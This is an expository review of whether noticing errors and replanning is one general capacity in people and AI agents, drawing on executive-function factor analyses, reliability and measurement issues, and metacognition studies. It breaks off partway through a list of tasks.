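# Is Noticing Errors and Replanning a Single General Capacity in Humans and AI Models?

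## What error-noticing and replanning are, and what would make them one capacity

Error-noticing and replanning are the abilities to recognize that a task has gone wrong, find out why, and change what to do next. Psychologists study them in people mostly as part of executive functions, the mental processes that control and coordinate other thinking (such as inhibiting a habit or shifting between tasks), and metacognition, which is judging and steering one's own thinking. Computer scientists now study the same abilities in AI models that carry out long tasks. Researchers in both fields disagree about whether these abilities are one general capacity, a few general components, or many skills specific to domains such as arithmetic, programming or travel.

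### The correction loop

A traveller with a job interview in another city at two o'clock is waiting for the 9:40 train. At 9:50 no train has come, and the departures board does not list one. An AI agent asked to total last month's sales for three shops writes and runs a short program, which stops with a message that no column called "price" exists. Both have reached *detection*, meaning they have registered that something is wrong, but neither has identified what it is.

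*Localization* means identifying the step or assumption that caused the error. The traveller looks at her phone and sees that she has been reading the weekend timetable, and that the weekday train left at 9:25. The agent opens the files and finds that one shop labels the column "unit_price", although the agent's program assumed that all three shops used the same label. *Correction* replaces the wrong step or answer with a right one, so the traveller switches to the weekday timetable and the agent changes the label. This isn't enough in either case, because the next direct train arrives after two o'clock and the third shop's file turns out to have no prices for the final week. Both therefore need *replanning*, which means changing the remaining steps because the old ones no longer lead to the goal. The traveller takes a regional train to a junction and a coach from there, and the agent works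 out the missing week's prices from invoices, so both can resume.

The whole sequence, from monitoring progress to resuming, is the correction loop. An agent that gets through it without outside help has achieved self-recovery.

Real cases are less orderly. People often repair first and explain later, as when they restart a computer, and a repair can introduce a new error. Errors detected late also leave more to undo. A person or model can also complete one stage and fail at the next. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) gives an example from calculus. A worked solution goes wrong at its fourth step, which gives the derivative of 2x as 1 instead of 2. The tested model detects that the final answer does not fit but places the first error at step five, so it detects the error without localizing it.

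Whether an agent notices an error also depends on how the error shows itself. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, calls a failure loud when a tool returns an explicit error, for instance after a timeout or a change to an input's name. A quiet failure is a wrong value in the right format. The missing "price" column was a loud failure. If one shop had listed its prices in pence and the others in pounds, the failure would have been quiet, because the program would have run to the end and printed a wrong total. An agent can read an error message without knowing anything about shops, but it needs some knowledge of them to see that a corner shop cannot have sold four million pounds' worth of groceries in a month. An agent's own mistakes tend to be quiet. For example, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, mention an agent that switches on roaming for the wrong phone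 line and receives a success message.

### Language models and agents

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) uses "language model" to mean a machine learning system that developers optimise to predict the next word in a sequence. A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. After this first training, developers commonly apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, making the rewarded behaviour more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out mathematics and programming as areas where developers can base the reward on verification of the answer. Many models also write a "chain of thought", which is text that works through intermediate steps before the final answer. A model can reconsider an earlier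 step in this text.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, taking actions with tools and reading the results. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes coding agents that read files, write and execute code, and issue commands to a computer. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the loop and stores notes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) counts retry and recovery logic as part of the harness. This complicates any claim about what a *model* can do, because if the harness automatically repeats every call that times out, the agent recovers from timeouts whether or not the model can.

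### Three views

The main positions differ on whether the ability to handle errors divides by stage and whether it divides by domain. If it divides by stage, someone could be good at detecting errors but poor at replanning. If it divides by domain, someone could be good at both in chess but poor at both in cooking.

The *single-capacity view* holds that one general ability drives both error-noticing and replanning in all domains. It is appealing partly because monitoring seems to sit above the thinking it monitors, so a feeling of "this isn't right" might be much the same whether it concerns a sum or a memory. *Metacognitive Domains Are Not Aligned along a Dimension of Internal-External Information Source* describes this intuition and states that only experiments can settle whether it is correct.

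On the *component view*, detection, localization, correction and replanning are separate abilities that each work across domains. Kraishan starts from a similar view, writing that handling tool failures "is not a single skill". *Errors and Action Monitoring* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2020) lists distinct mechanisms for preventing, detecting, inhibiting and correcting errors in people's quick physical actions, and for adjusting behavior afterwards.

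The *domain-bound view* holds that noticing and fixing errors depends mainly on knowledge of the domain. *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts* describes a possible example. A student who was asked to find the mistake in a printed solution set the text aside, solved the problem himself with a standard inequality, and compared the two solutions. Someone who did not know the inequality could not have used that method, however vigilant.

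| Evidence | Single-capacity view | Component view | Domain-bound view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores across individuals | Those who do well at one stage in one domain tend to do well at every stage in every domain | Scores for the same stage go together across domains; scores for different stages go together less | Scores go together within a domain and follow knowledge of it |
| Damage or disruption | Harms all stages and domains together | Can harm one stage in all domains and spare the other stages | Can harm error-handling in one domain and spare it elsewhere |
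| Internal activity | The same mechanism is at work in every case | Each stage has its own mechanism, which serves many domains | Different domains use different mechanisms |
| Training | Gains spread across stages and domains | Gains spread to the same stage in other domains | Gains stay where the trained knowledge applies |

Mixtures are possible, and one of them may well be right. Detection could be general while correction depends on domain knowledge.

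Whether noticing errors and replanning is a single general capacity matters for forecasts of autonomous AI, because how long an agent can work alone depends partly on how well it repairs its own errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that when agents act alone, people have less chance to intervene before a failure does harm. If agents use the same capacity to repair errors in every field, progress in programming, where automatic checks are easy to run, could let them work unsupervised for longer in many other fields at about the same time. Autonomy would spread field by field, giving people more warning, if repair depends mostly on knowledge of each domain.

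### Correlation, and why it does not reveal a mechanism

Correlations are the easiest evidence to collect. When many tests correlate positively across people, a single unobserved variable, called a latent factor, might account for the pattern. Researchers infer this factor from the correlations among scores. In the simplest case, each test's loading is its correlation with the factor.

Suppose one factor, F, drives two tests of error-noticing, one in arithmetic and one in proofreading, with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6. On a standard scale, where every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

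arithmetic = 0.7 × F + e₁

proofreading = 0.6 × F + e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ stand for luck and whatever is specific to each test. If they are unrelated to F and to each other, only F makes the two scores correlate, and the correlation should be 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. F then accounts for 49% of the variance in arithmetic scores (0.7²) and 36% of the variance in proofreading scores (0.6²). A correlation of 0.60 in the data would mean that something besides F links the tests, or that the loadings are wrong. Two tests are too few to check whether one factor explains the scores, because many pairs of loadings multiply to 0.42. With four tests, this can be checked because four loadings have to reproduce six correlations.

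But even a model that passes this check leaves open what F is. A good fit does not show that the factor causes the scores. That is an extra assumption, as *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* stresses. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) contrasts a set of cheap thermometers with an economic index. The thermometer readings agree because the temperature causes them all. An economic index also summarises many numbers that move together, but it causes none of them.

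The same correlation of 0.42 can arise without any general capacity. One way is through what psychologists call sampling. If each test draws equally on 50 small, unrelated processes, such as reading speed or memory for digits, and the tests share 21 of them, the correlation is 21/50, or 0.42. None of the shared processes need have anything to do with errors.

Another route is mutualism, in which abilities help one another to grow. In the model of van der Maas and colleagues, each ability x grows towards a ceiling K of its own and gets a boost of strength M from the others. When growth stops, two abilities satisfy

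x₁ = K₁ + M × x₂

x₂ = K₂ + M × x₁

If the ceilings K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and vary equally across people, the correlation between the two abilities is 2M / (1 + M²), which is again 0.42 when M = 0.22. More tests do not always distinguish the explanations. Van der Maas and colleagues note that a mutualism model with equal boosts and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same pattern of covariances.

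They also distinguish why individuals differ from how a mind does something. Hours of practice may explain much of the difference between chess players, but almost nothing about how anyone chooses a move.

Researchers can run the same statistics on AI models, with models in place of people and benchmark tasks in place of test items. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls this analogy mathematical rather than cognitive. A common factor is harder to interpret in models, however, because they differ enormously in size. Kearns argues that a factor across models may simply reflect size, which has no counterpart in human samples. If large models beat small ones at both error-finding and French vocabulary, the two scores will correlate even if the abilities share no mechanism.

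A low correlation is just as hard to interpret. If everyone in the sample has the capacity to about the same degree, there is little variation to correlate. Noisy tests also lower the correlation. If half the variance in each score is due to chance, a true correlation of 0.42 shows up as 0.21.

### Dissociation of the stages

Neuropsychologists, who study patients with brain injuries, look for dissociations, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. A patient who can point out her errors but cannot correct them suggests that correction needs something detection does not. But correction may just be harder, and a mild loss of one shared capacity would show first on the harder task. Researchers therefore value double dissociations, in which a second patient shows the reverse pattern. The standard example, repeated in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, is that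 damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof that this pattern rules out any theory in which a single process of strength *p* governs both detection and correction, and neither score falls when *p* rises. If detection is better but correction is worse in the second of two conditions, the change in detection requires *p* to have risen, while the change in correction requires it to have fallen, which is a contradiction.

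The proof depends on whether a higher score on each measure means better or worse performance. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* points out that reversing the scale of one measure turns a dissociation into an association. People may slow down after a mistake because they are being careful or because they have lost track of the task, and a researcher has to decide which before treating slowness as a good or a bad score. A double dissociation also does not show that the processes are isolated modules, or that there are only two of them.

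With AI agents, experimenters can directly vary what the agent is told about its error. Dokme and colleagues save the state of a task just after an error and let different agents resume from it with no help, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or guidance on the repair. If an agent fails with the notice but succeeds with the location, it probably had trouble locating the error. Kraishan scores three stages separately within each run: whether the agent treats a result as a problem, whether its next action differs from the one that failed, and whether it still reaches the same end state as a run without the fault. He counts a fault as detected only if the agent's text mentions a problem, so an agent that notices the fault but writes nothing about it is scored as having missed it.

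### Shared internal mechanism

Brain scans and recordings of a model's internal activity give more direct evidence about mechanism than test scores do. Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018), in *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, scanned people while they judged their own performance on a perception task and a memory task, and compared the patterns of brain activity. They matched the tasks for stimuli and performance so that a difference in difficulty would not be mistaken for a difference in mechanism.

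Two tasks may engage the same brain region because both are surprising or tiring, and one region can house several mechanisms, so overlap doesn't establish a shared capacity. Similarly, researchers may find activity in a language model that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but the model may not use it. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) points out that, in comparisons between models and brains, similar activity cannot show whether two stages of processing are separable. Researchers can test separability by intervening, and *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) describes damaging one component of a model and recording which abilities break down. It also cautions against equating such components with areas of the brain. For error-handling, the informative experiment would disable whatever carries the detection signal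 in one domain and check whether detection fails in the others.

### Transfer of training

Transfer is improvement on untrained tasks that results from training on others. *Cognitive Training* calls it near when the domains are closely related, as when algebra helps with geometry, and far when they are only loosely related, as when algebra helps with Chinese. Far transfer is the most distinctive prediction of the single-capacity view, though the component view also predicts it within a stage. A well-controlled training study provides better evidence about cause than correlations do, because the experimenter changes one thing and observes the effect.

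But transfer results can mislead. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* notes that a gain on a similar task may come from a better underlying skill or only from a strategy that fits both tasks. For example, a person who learns to reread every answer will catch more slips in many subjects without getting better at sensing them. A lack of transfer may only mean that the training never changed the capacity, so the study should first show that trainees catch more errors in new problems from the trained domain.

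Language models allow a cleaner comparison than people do. A researcher can train one copy of a model to find errors in programs, give an identical copy the same amount of practice writing programs without looking for errors, and then test both on finding errors in, for example, legal contracts. Any difference in their results comes from the error training, not from extra practice with code. However, the researcher can't easily find a domain that is new to a large model, because its pretraining text usually includes contracts and corrections to them.

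## How scores on executive function tests correlate across people

Psychologists have given sets of executive function tests to thousands of people and measured how their scores correlate. The tests are relevant to replanning because changing a plan usually requires holding back a habitual response, discarding outdated information or switching to another rule. They are less directly relevant to error detection because none of the standard tests described below scores whether people notice their own errors.

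Before 2000, correlations between the complex tests that clinicians use were usually 0.40 or lower, and many researchers took this as evidence of several separate abilities. In *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000) considered this conclusion premature. Every test of mental control also requires other skills, and people differ in those skills too. Psychologists call this the task impurity problem, and it can make two tests of the same ability look unrelated. For example, one volunteer in their study had great difficulty with a test that involved naming colours because of colour blindness, not poor control.

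### Nine tests and three abilities

To get around the problem, Miyake and colleagues gave 137 students at the University of Colorado three simple tests for each of three abilities. Inhibition means holding back a dominant response. Updating means replacing old information in working memory, where people hold and manipulate information for the current task. Shifting means switching between tasks or rules. The three tests of each ability otherwise made quite different demands, so whatever their scores had in common probably reflected that ability.

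| Ability | Test | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | Antisaccade | Resists looking at a flash in order to catch an arrow that appears briefly on the other side |
| Inhibition | Stop-signal | Sorts words into animals and non-animals, but withholds the answer when a tone sounds |
| Inhibition | Stroop | Names the ink colour of a word such as BLUE printed in red |
| Updating | Keep track | Recalls the last word shown from each of four or five categories |
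| Updating | Tone monitoring | Counts high, medium and low tones separately and responds to every fourth one of each |
| Updating | Letter memory | Keeps repeating the last four letters of a list of unknown length |
| Shifting | Plus–minus | Alternates between adding 3 and subtracting 3 |
| Shifting | Number–letter | Judges either the number or the letter in a pair such as 7G, depending on its position |
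| Shifting | Local–global | Counts the lines in a large figure or in the small figures that form it, depending on the colour |

Miyake and colleagues found low correlations between individual tests, at 0.34 or less. They then used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher decides in advance which tests belong to which factor and a program finds the loadings that best reproduce the data. They compared several models by their misfit (χ²), which is larger when a model's predictions are further from the data. The misfit was 20.3 for a model with three correlated factors, 36.2 for one with a single factor for all nine tests, and 47.0 for one with three uncorrelated factors. Both increases over the first model were too large to attribute to chance.

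The estimated correlations between the factors were 0.63 for updating and inhibition, 0.56 for updating and shifting, and 0.42 for inhibition and shifting. A correlation of 1 would mean that two factors were the same ability, so these students' results suggest that the three abilities are related but distinct.

The evidence for separating updating from inhibition was weak. The 95% confidence interval for their correlation ran from 0.30 to 0.96. Treating them as one ability raised the model's misfit by 4.0, just above the 3.84 threshold for statistical significance. Miyake and colleagues cautioned that the abilities might be harder to separate in a group more varied than college students.

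### The card sort and the tower

The same students took five complex tests, two of which involve something like replanning. In one, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by colour, number or shape without knowing which is correct, and the computer marks each choice RIGHT or WRONG. After eight correct choices in a row, the rule changes. The score is the number of times people keep using the old rule. The task resembles the correction loop without the detection step, because the computer marks the errors and the person has to work out that the rule has changed and find the new one.

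In the Tower of Hanoi, people rearrange disks on three pegs to match a target. They may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The score is the number of moves they take.

Shifting alone was enough to predict card sorting (standardised coefficient 0.38), and inhibition alone was enough to predict performance on the tower (0.37). Inhibition probably matters on the tower because the right move often looks wrong. In the shortest solutions to the two puzzles, 26% of moves took a disk away from its final peg, and 33% blocked a peg that had to be clear later. When students first strayed from the shortest solution, 68% of the time it was where that solution called for a blocking move.

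Scores on the two tests correlated at −0.02. If one planning ability largely determined how well people did on both, the correlation should have been clearly positive. But a correlation near zero doesn't show that the abilities behind the tests are unrelated. Each factor explains only about 14% of the variance in its test, and the factors correlate at 0.42, so the three-factor model predicts a correlation of 0.38 × 0.42 × 0.37 = 0.06. With about 134 students, the 95% interval around −0.02 runs from roughly −0.19 to 0.15, so the data can't distinguish a small overlap from none.

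The Tower of Hanoi may not require much planning either. Most people choose whichever move makes the disks look more like the target, and Miyake and colleagues concluded that the usual version should not count as a planning test. They expected people who work out a chain of subgoals to rely more on updating working memory. *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology* similarly attributes performance on planning tests in general to component processes that other complex tests also involve.

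These results fit the component view better than the single-capacity view, but the components are not the stages of the correction loop. In the card sort, changing course depended mainly on shifting, while in the tower task it depended mainly on inhibition.

Updating predicted scores (0.61) on operation span, a test in which people remember words while checking sums. When students tried to say random numbers, inhibition predicted how well they avoided counting in sequence, and updating predicted how evenly they used the digits. None of the three abilities predicted how well people traced mazes while thinking up words, so the list of executive functions is probably incomplete.

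### A common factor with two additions

Miyake and colleagues suggested two explanations for the correlations between their factors. All nine tests may require people to keep a goal in mind, or all may require them to suppress something irrelevant. They also discussed a proposal that comes close to the single-capacity view. Engle and colleagues had proposed that people need "controlled attention", a capacity independent of domain, to monitor errors, resolve conflicts and search memory.

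From 2008 onwards, Friedman, Miyake and colleagues used a different model, called a nested-factor model, in which every test loads on a common factor. Updating and shifting tests also load on a factor of their own:

inhibition test = a × common + e

updating test = a × common + b × updating-specific + e

shifting test = a × common + c × shifting-specific + e

a, b and c are loadings, which can differ from test to test, and e is whatever remains. The three factors do not correlate with one another. If every test had a loading of 0.5 on the common factor, and updating and shifting tests had loadings of 0.4 on their specific factors, two updating tests would correlate at 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41. An updating test and a shifting test would correlate at 0.25, as would two inhibition tests. Inhibition has no factor of its own because, in these researchers' data, the common factor accounted for everything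 the inhibition tests shared.

Friedman and Miyake interpret the common factor as the ability to keep a goal active and use it to steer other mental processes. They think the updating-specific factor reflects working memory and retrieval, and the shifting-specific factor reflects how easily people replace one goal with another. Keeping a goal active could plausibly help people detect errors, since they need something to compare a result with. But the model includes no measure of error detection, so this is a conjecture.

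Whatever the common factor measures, it is stable over time. *Genetic and Environmental Associations Between Processing Speed and Executive Functions* (Karhadkar, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) analysed data on 797 twins who took executive tests at about 17 and again at about 29. The correlation between the two ages was 0.89 for the common factor, 0.96 for the updating-specific factor and 0.71 for the shifting-specific factor. Temporary states, such as tiredness on the day of testing, could not produce correlations that high.

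### How well the models replicate

Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues (2018), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, reviewed factor analyses of 46 samples totaling 9,756 people. The original researchers chose a one-factor model for 8 samples, two factors for 18, three for 14, four for one, five for one, and a nested model for 4. They chose a single factor for about half of the preschool samples, but for no sample of adolescents or adults.

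Karr and colleagues then tested how stable such results are. They used the published correlations from 21 samples to simulate 5,000 new samples from each, then fitted seven models to each simulated sample. A model passed if the calculation reached a proper solution and the fit met a lenient conventional threshold. The table gives average pass rates for four of the models. Each range covers two measures of fit, and the averages for children exclude preschoolers.

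| Model | Adults | Children and adolescents |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | 8–13% | 32–36% |
| Two factors, with inhibition and updating merged | 19–36% | 13–20% |
| Three correlated factors | 25–32% | 11–21% |
| Nested model | 41–42% | 21–31% |

The nested model did best in adults, but it failed more often than it passed. In three high-quality studies that used the same tests, it passed in at least 72% of simulated samples, but it did not consistently outperform the alternatives when Karr and colleagues compared them directly. A one-factor model did best in children. This may be because executive functions separate as children grow up, but it may also be an artefact of shorter test batteries. Studies of children more often had only two tests per ability, which makes it hard to identify a separate factor.

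Karr and colleagues found it suspicious how often published studies reported a model that fitted. Every study reported at least one, even though statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect, averaged 0.44 and only a fifth of the studies reached the usual target of 0.80. When Karr and colleagues simulated new samples, the models that the original researchers had accepted passed only 33% to 44% of the time.

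One likely reason is that failed attempts stay unpublished. Another is that researchers can change tests or scoring methods until a model fits. For example, sixteen adult studies used a version of the Stroop test and scored it in six ways. Karr and colleagues therefore offer only tentative support for the nested model.

Later work has not settled the matter. In *The Psychometric Structure of Executive Functions*, Rosales, Wong and Looney (2023) used a meta-analysis to question the three-factor model and favoured a network model, in which measures of executive functions are linked directly to one another. In *Unity or Diversity in Executive Functions*, Veraksa, Charkhabi and colleagues (2025) still described the findings as mixed when they studied the question in 500 children aged five to nine.

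### Noisy scores can hide a shared ability

Many executive tests use a difference score. On the Stroop test, for instance, researchers subtract the time people take to name colours in an easy condition from the time they take when the word conflicts with the ink. Almost everyone is slower in the second condition, and in one large replication project every attempt reproduced the effect. But Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that an effect of similar size in everyone is a poor basis for ranking people. They define reliability as a ratio:

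reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

Subtracting people's speed in one condition from their speed in another removes much of the variance between people but leaves the error. Suppose that in each condition the variance between people is 100, the error variance is 25, and average speed doesn't change between sessions. Each condition then has a reliability of 100/125 = 0.80. If people's true speeds in the two conditions correlate at 0.9, the variance of the true differences is 100 + 100 − 2 × 0.9 × 100 = 20. The error variances sum to 50, so the reliability of the difference is only 20/70 = 0.29.

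Hedge and colleagues observed the same pattern when they tested students twice, three weeks apart. One of their tests was the flanker task, in which people report the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it. In the first group of students, response times had a reliability of 0.74 in the easy condition and 0.66 in the hard one, but the difference between the two times had a reliability of only 0.40. The Stroop difference was more reliable, at 0.60 and 0.66 in two groups.

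Low reliability shrinks correlations. Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two abilities correlate at 0.8 and each test has a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.32, so a researcher could easily mistake two closely related abilities for mostly separate ones. A reliability of 0.4 is at the low end. *The common factor of executive functions* (Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 406 measures in which difference scores for inhibition had an average reliability of 0.63, which would give an observed correlation of 0.50.

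The upper end of the interval around the correlation between the card sort and the tower is 0.15. If both tests had a reliability of 0.4, the formula would give a true correlation of about 0.38 for that value. Under that assumption, the tests could still depend modestly on a shared ability, but a strong dependence is hard to reconcile with the data.

Correcting for noise does not always reveal a common ability. When Hedge and colleagues applied the formula to their own results, the correlation between the stop-signal task and a similar test of withholding responses rose from 0.52 to 0.90, but the correlation between the flanker and Stroop time differences rose only from 0.14 to 0.25. Some correlations became more negative. For example, people who were slower to stop a response tended to lose less time to distracting arrows, and the correction changed that correlation from −0.14 to −0.31.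 If all these tests measured a single ability to control responses, people who did poorly on one should tend to do poorly on the others. Differences in how people trade speed against accuracy may explain some of the unexpected results.

Factor analysis handles part of the problem because it assigns noise to the remainder e. This is how Miyake and colleagues found factor correlations of 0.42 to 0.63 when no two of their nine tests correlated above 0.34. But factor analysis can't recover a signal that the tests barely contain, and Karr and colleagues think weak tests help explain why so many models failed in their simulations.

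Better tests would help more. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that tests redesigned to make people process the conflicting information gave reliable individual scores from fewer than 100 trials per task. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* shows that unreliable measures also shrink differences between groups, such as patients and healthy people, so better tests would improve those comparisons as well as correlations.

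### The missing inhibition factor

Noise may not be the only reason inhibition tests correlate so weakly. In the study by Miyake and colleagues, the correlations among the three inhibition tests were 0.18 to 0.20. Löffler and colleagues describe how Rey-Mermet and colleagues later gave people 11 inhibition tests and found no coherent pattern across them. The results suggested two correlated abilities, one for holding back dominant responses and one for ignoring distractors. A second study, which scored accuracy instead of time, also found no coherent factor. Other researchers have failed to find one even after allowing for trial-to-trial noise.

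Defenders of the nested model can reply that their model doesn't need a separate inhibition factor. In the adult studies that Karr and colleagues re-analysed, the average correlation between inhibition tests was 0.16, as expected if each test had a loading of 0.4 on the common factor. But the common factor would then explain only 16% of the variance in each test, so how well someone resists one kind of wrong response would only weakly predict how well they resist another.

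### Whether the common factor is speed

Löffler and colleagues went further and argued that the common factor measures nothing but the speed at which people take in information. They tested 148 people aged 18 to 60 on nine executive tests and three elementary ones, such as reporting whether a plus sign appeared on the left or the right. They analysed the answers with the drift–diffusion model, which treats a decision as a noisy build-up of evidence towards one of two boundaries:

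evidence at time t = starting point + v × t + noise

The drift rate v is the average speed at which evidence for the correct answer accumulates. The distance between the boundaries represents how cautious the person is, and a third parameter is the time taken to perceive the stimulus and press the key. Because the model uses both response times and errors, it can distinguish a person who takes in information slowly from one who is careful.

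When Löffler and colleagues used drift rates as scores, the inhibition, updating and shifting factors correlated at 0.75 to 0.89, and one common factor described the data almost as well as three separate ones. A speed factor based on the three elementary tests explained all of the variance in that common factor. If this is correct, people who do well across executive tests may just process information faster, and the correlations are not evidence of a general capacity for control.

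The result depends heavily on how the researchers scored the tests. Drift-rate differences between easy and hard conditions were too unreliable to use, so they used drift rates from the hard conditions alone. Those scores reflect general speed as well as any extra demand on control, so a large speed component is unsurprising. The elementary tests also made executive demands. In one, people had to hold five digits in memory and say whether another digit was among them. The final model also fell slightly short of the researchers' own thresholds for acceptable fit.

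Karhadkar and colleagues found a different result using scores that either subtracted performance on an easier condition or measured accuracy. They measured speed separately, with timed arithmetic and tests of matching symbols and strings of characters. Speed and the common executive factor correlated at 0.68 in adolescence and 0.67 at age 29, so they shared a little under half of their variance. Neither 95% interval for the correlations went above 0.75.

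The twins' later scores are also evidence against the idea that speed is the foundation of executive functions. Twins with a higher common factor at 17 were somewhat faster at 29 than their earlier speed would predict (a standardised effect of 0.16), while early speed did not predict later executive functions beyond their earlier level. Karhadkar and colleagues treat this result cautiously because the executive tests changed between the two ages. They also cite Segura and colleagues (2025) as questioning whether speed and executive functions are separable. Speed probably accounts for a good part of what executive tests have in common, though how much depends on the scoring.

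### Positive correlations without a single cause

Even a well-measured common factor need not be one mechanism. The sampling explanation is that tests correlate because they share some of many small processes. Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is a more specific version of this explanation. It proposes that far more tests draw on executive processes than on verbal or spatial processes, and that executive processes act as a bottleneck. A test-taker must meet both the executive and the specialised demands of a problem, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in the other.

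Suppose Ann meets the executive demands of a typical problem 90% of the time and Ben does so 50% of the time, while both meet its verbal or spatial demands 80% of the time. If success on the two kinds of demand is independent, Ann solves 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the verbal problems and 72% of the spatial ones, and Ben solves 40% of each. Verbal and spatial scores would correlate across people like these, even though they don't differ in verbal or spatial skill.

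The executive demands also don't have to draw on one ability. For example, one problem may require updating and inhibition, while another requires inhibition and shifting. The theory is therefore consistent with the near-zero correlation between the card sort and the tower, since the two tests seem to share few executive processes.

Mutualism, in which abilities strengthen one another as they develop, could also produce these correlations. A child who is good at keeping track of instructions might gain more from practice at switching between them, and getting better at switching could in turn help the child keep track of them.

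The twin results include a possible example of mutualism, since a higher common executive factor at 17 preceded a gain in speed. But the effect ran in only one direction, and mutualism requires each ability to improve the other. The pattern across ages also fits a simple version of mutualism poorly. If correlations build up during childhood, one factor should describe adults better than children, but Karr and colleagues found that it described children better. That comparison is uncertain because the test batteries for children were shorter.

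High heritability doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. In the twin data, genetic influences accounted for 98% of the variance in the common factor at age 17 and 89% at age 29. Genes might act on one control mechanism, act on many separate processes that several tests share, or raise the limits on how far abilities can develop, with those abilities then reinforcing one another.

### The relation to general intelligence

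General intelligence is a factor that researchers infer from positive correlations among many mental tests. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* cites Kovacs and Conway, and Engle and Kane, for the view that cognitive control is the main source of differences in overall cognitive ability. If so, a common executive factor and general intelligence should be closely related.

Löffler and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.43, so the two factors shared about 18% of their variance. Their speed factor had a similar correlation, 0.46. Karhadkar and colleagues note that in the nested model, the updating-specific factor is related to intelligence even after accounting for the common factor. Intelligence tests therefore seem to draw on working memory as well as on whatever all executive tests share.

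If people who find mistakes in arithmetic also find them in prose, the reason may be that they are quicker or have better working memory, rather than a general capacity to handle errors. Researchers would have to measure speed and intelligence separately before attributing the correlation to such a capacity.

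## Whether people who catch their errors or plan well in one task do so in another

Metacognition studies measure something closer to error detection than standard executive tests do. Participants answer many questions and, after each one, rate how confident they are that their answer is right. If noticing errors is a general ability, people whose confidence is a good guide to their errors in one task should show the same pattern in others.

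Confidence ratings are still only an indirect measure of error detection, because the researcher prompts a judgment after every answer, whereas the traveller on the platform had to notice without prompting that something was wrong.

### Calibration and resolution

Suppose Clara and David each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Clara is 90% confident in every answer. David is 60% confident in each of his right answers and 30% confident in each of his wrong ones, so his average confidence is 51%. *Calibration* is the match between average confidence and accuracy. Clara and David are about equally badly calibrated, since she is 20 points overconfident and he is 19 points underconfident. *Resolution*, also called metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. David's ratings separate them perfectly, while Clara's don't separate them at all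 because she rates every answer the same. Metacognitive bias usually means a person's overall level of confidence.

Resolution matters more than calibration for fixing errors. Someone who got 70 of 100 answers right and gave each one 70% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but have no idea which thirty to redo. Calibration may still affect whether people check their work at all, and Clara probably wouldn't check hers.

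A common measure of resolution, called AUROC2, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. But Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition* that such measures also depend on how well people do the task itself. For example, someone who guesses every answer cannot tell which guesses were right. Resolution could therefore correlate across two tasks just because the same people are good at both.

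The M-ratio is meant to remove this influence. It starts with d′, a measure of how well someone does a two-choice task. Suppose the task is to say which of two circles contains more dots. One person answers "left" on 84% of the trials where the left circle has more, and on 16% of the trials where it doesn't. The function z converts each proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve:

d′ = z(0.84) − z(0.16) = 1 − (−1) = 2

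The next step uses the confidence ratings. A program finds the d′ at which an ideal judge of their own answers would separate right from wrong exactly as well as this person's ratings do. This value is called meta-d′. If it is 1.4, then

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′ = 1.4 / 2 = 0.7

A value of 1 is ideal. Fleming and Lau take a value of 0.7 to mean that the person loses 30% of the evidence behind their answers when judging them.

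### Vision, memory and knowledge

Song, Kanai and colleagues (2011) ran an early test of generality in *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks*. They had the same people judge two unrelated properties of visual stimuli. Resolution, or how well people's confidence distinguished their correct answers from their errors, correlated strongly between the two tasks, although performance did not.

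The result doesn't seem to extend far beyond perception. In *Human Metacognition Across Domains*, Rouault, McWilliams and colleagues (2018) combined 19 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.27 between resolution in one task and resolution in another. The correlation was 0.55 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.76) between perceptual tasks, such as seeing and hearing, but 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.21) between perception and memory, and this smaller correlation could be due to chance.

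Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, suspected that earlier samples of 23 to 52 people had been too small to find a correlation. They tested 181 young adults in Grenoble on four tasks, each with 40 two-choice questions:

- Episodic memory: choosing which of two words had appeared with a cue word in a list studied earlier.
- General knowledge: answering questions on subjects such as art and geography.
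- Vision: choosing the circle with more dots.
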